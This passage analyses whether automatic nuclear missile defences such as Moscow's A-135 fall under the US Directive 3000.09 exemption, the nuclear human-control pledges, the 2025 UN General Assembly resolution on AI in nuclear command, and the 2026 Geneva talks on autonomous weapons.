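American policy already reflects a version of the argument for automatic missile defence, because it exempts certain supervised defences from a review that most autonomous weapons must pass. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the weapons under review before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

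The directive binds only the American military, which has no nuclear interceptors in service today. Applying its wording to a defence like Moscow's can show whether the exception would cover nuclear interceptors.

| Condition for the exemption | Would a Moscow-style nuclear defence meet it? |
|---|---|
| An operator supervises the weapon | Only if he could stop an engagement in time, which is uncertain for the A-135 |
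| It engages "materiel targets" | Yes, since warheads are objects |
| It provides local, static defence | Probably, although the defended area is large |
| It protects "installations with personnel" | Doubtful for a whole city; easier to argue for a missile base |
| It intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks" | Yes |

The main obstacle to fitting Moscow's defences within the US Department of Defense directive is the place they protect. Moscow contains many military installations, but calling the city itself an installation would be a strange use of the word. A modern version of Safeguard, guarding missile silos and their crews, would fit better. The directive's 2023 text includes "networked defense", so the weapon can be somewhere other than the place it protects. The same clause in the earlier version referred only to "static defense of manned installations".

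The exemption does not limit the interceptor's explosive power. The directive's list of weapons it does not cover includes mines and unguided munitions but not nuclear weapons. Under a literal reading, a supervised nuclear interceptor guarding a base could skip the senior review for autonomous weapons, just as a gun with ordinary shells could. The drafters probably never considered this possibility. Their conditions concern the target and the kind of attack, which is sensible when the interceptor's explosion is small. Requiring the interceptor to carry a conventional charge would exclude nuclear interceptors from the exemption.

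A weapon that skipped that review would still be subject to the rest of the directive. Its designers would have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and show that the system completes engagements within the time and area the commander intends, or else stops or prompts an operator for more instructions. They would also have to match its safety mechanisms to the likely consequences of an unintended engagement, so those for a nuclear charge should be very strict. Permission to use a nuclear weapon would still be decided separately.

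But "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a human to approve every launch. Horowitz points out that officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that the directive does not contain. A commander who understood the system and ordered it into automatic operation against a particular attack might satisfy the wording. American policy on autonomous weapons would then allow the arrangement Derkach seems to have described at the Don-2N, as long as an operator could still intervene.

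### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further in their statements about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems, quotes from both statements, though it credits the earlier one only to France and Britain.

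The United States and China agreed on a shorter wording, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read literally, this would cover a nuclear-armed 53T6 interceptor, though the two governments were surely thinking of attacks on an enemy.

It is less obvious which decision the American and Chinese wording would cover. If a leader orders combat mode knowing that the order includes nuclear release, he has arguably made the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the computers are carrying it out. If the order only turns on a radar and the computers choose to fire, a machine has made the decision. The wording would allow the first arrangement and rule out the second, but an outside observer could hardly tell them apart.

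The earlier commitment is harder to reconcile with a fully automatic mode. It promises human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In fully automatic mode, computers handle both the tracking and sorting of objects, which would inform the decision, and the interceptor launch, which would execute it.

Ordering an automatic defence into combat mode differs from ordering the launch of an offensive missile, because people choose the offensive missile's target before it leaves the ground, whereas the defence selects its targets after the order. A defender of automatic interception could still liken the two orders, since an intercontinental missile also carries out its mission by itself. Once it has left its silo, its computer steers it and its fuze sets off the warhead, and nobody thinks a person should approve the explosion. The comparison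 would be much closer if someone had to approve the list of incoming objects before the first interceptor was launched.

Russia joined neither commitment, and its 2024 policy contains no separate promise about automated systems. The countries that did join are not known to have any nuclear-armed missile interceptors in service, so their promises required no change to such weapons.

### Russia's vote at the United Nations

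On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The demand includes systems that use artificial intelligence but is not limited to them, so the A-135's fixed algorithms would not exempt it. The A-135's command-computing centre controls interceptors designed for nuclear charges, so the demand seems to cover the system, at least when the charges are on the missiles.

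A second, narrower paragraph urges nuclear-armed states to declare that command systems using artificial intelligence "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution does not define artificial intelligence. Most engineers today would probably not apply the term to a Soviet program that follows fixed rules, so Russia could make this declaration without changing the A-135.

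Some of the dangers the Assembly listed apply to older computers. Malfunction, intrusion and shorter decision times would all matter for the A-135. Others, such as hallucinations and biases in training data, concern systems that learn from examples, and would become relevant to Moscow's defence if engineers gave it trained software.

The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 115 to 8 in favour on 6 November, according to the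 Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Russia's vote shows only that it declined to endorse the resolution's demand. It is not evidence that Russia's nuclear systems fire by themselves, since the United States, Britain and France voted the same way and each had already promised to keep people in control. A government can oppose a resolution because it dislikes the wording, distrusts the sponsors or does not want other countries asking about its command systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis published by the Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear-armed states and the rest.

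Russia's other votes suggest that it does not want the General Assembly to deal with military AI at all. It was one of five countries to oppose a broader resolution on the subject, which 167 supported. In November 2026 an Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a resolution on AI that Russia had drafted. That resolution calls for developing countries to have wider access to the technology and explicitly excludes military applications, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

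The 2025 resolution also placed nuclear command systems on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. Its wording does not specify whether human control extends to defensive nuclear weapons, or whether such control means giving one order at the start or approving each engagement. A stronger text could ask governments to answer both questions.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

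Separate talks deal with autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The treaty has individual protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any country among them can block a decision.

According to Prompt Media, a group of government experts agreed on 4 September 2026 on a final report that contained elements for a future instrument but did not settle the instrument's legal form. The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted them to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

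The members agreed in the early hours of 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument. Anews reports that the experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, but the members have not committed to one. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats said that Russian objections over procedure had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

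Even if the talks succeed, the result may not cover the A-135. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on "sensor processing rather than human input", and an automatic missile defence does that. But the convention concerns conventional weapons, and an interceptor with a nuclear charge is not one. Lawyers could argue about the status of a 53T6 whose charge is stored 80 kilometres away. Russia would presumably say that the missile is part of a nuclear system, and it could block any text that implied otherwise.

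Promises about nuclear use would not apply to a conventionally armed successor, but rules on autonomous weapons might. Those rules would probably be fairly lenient, since an interceptor attacks objects and behaves more predictably than a weapon searching for people on a battlefield. The nuclear-armed interceptor, whose explosion is more dangerous, could fall outside those rules, leaving its autonomy unrestricted unless governments addressed it explicitly in their promises about nuclear weapons.
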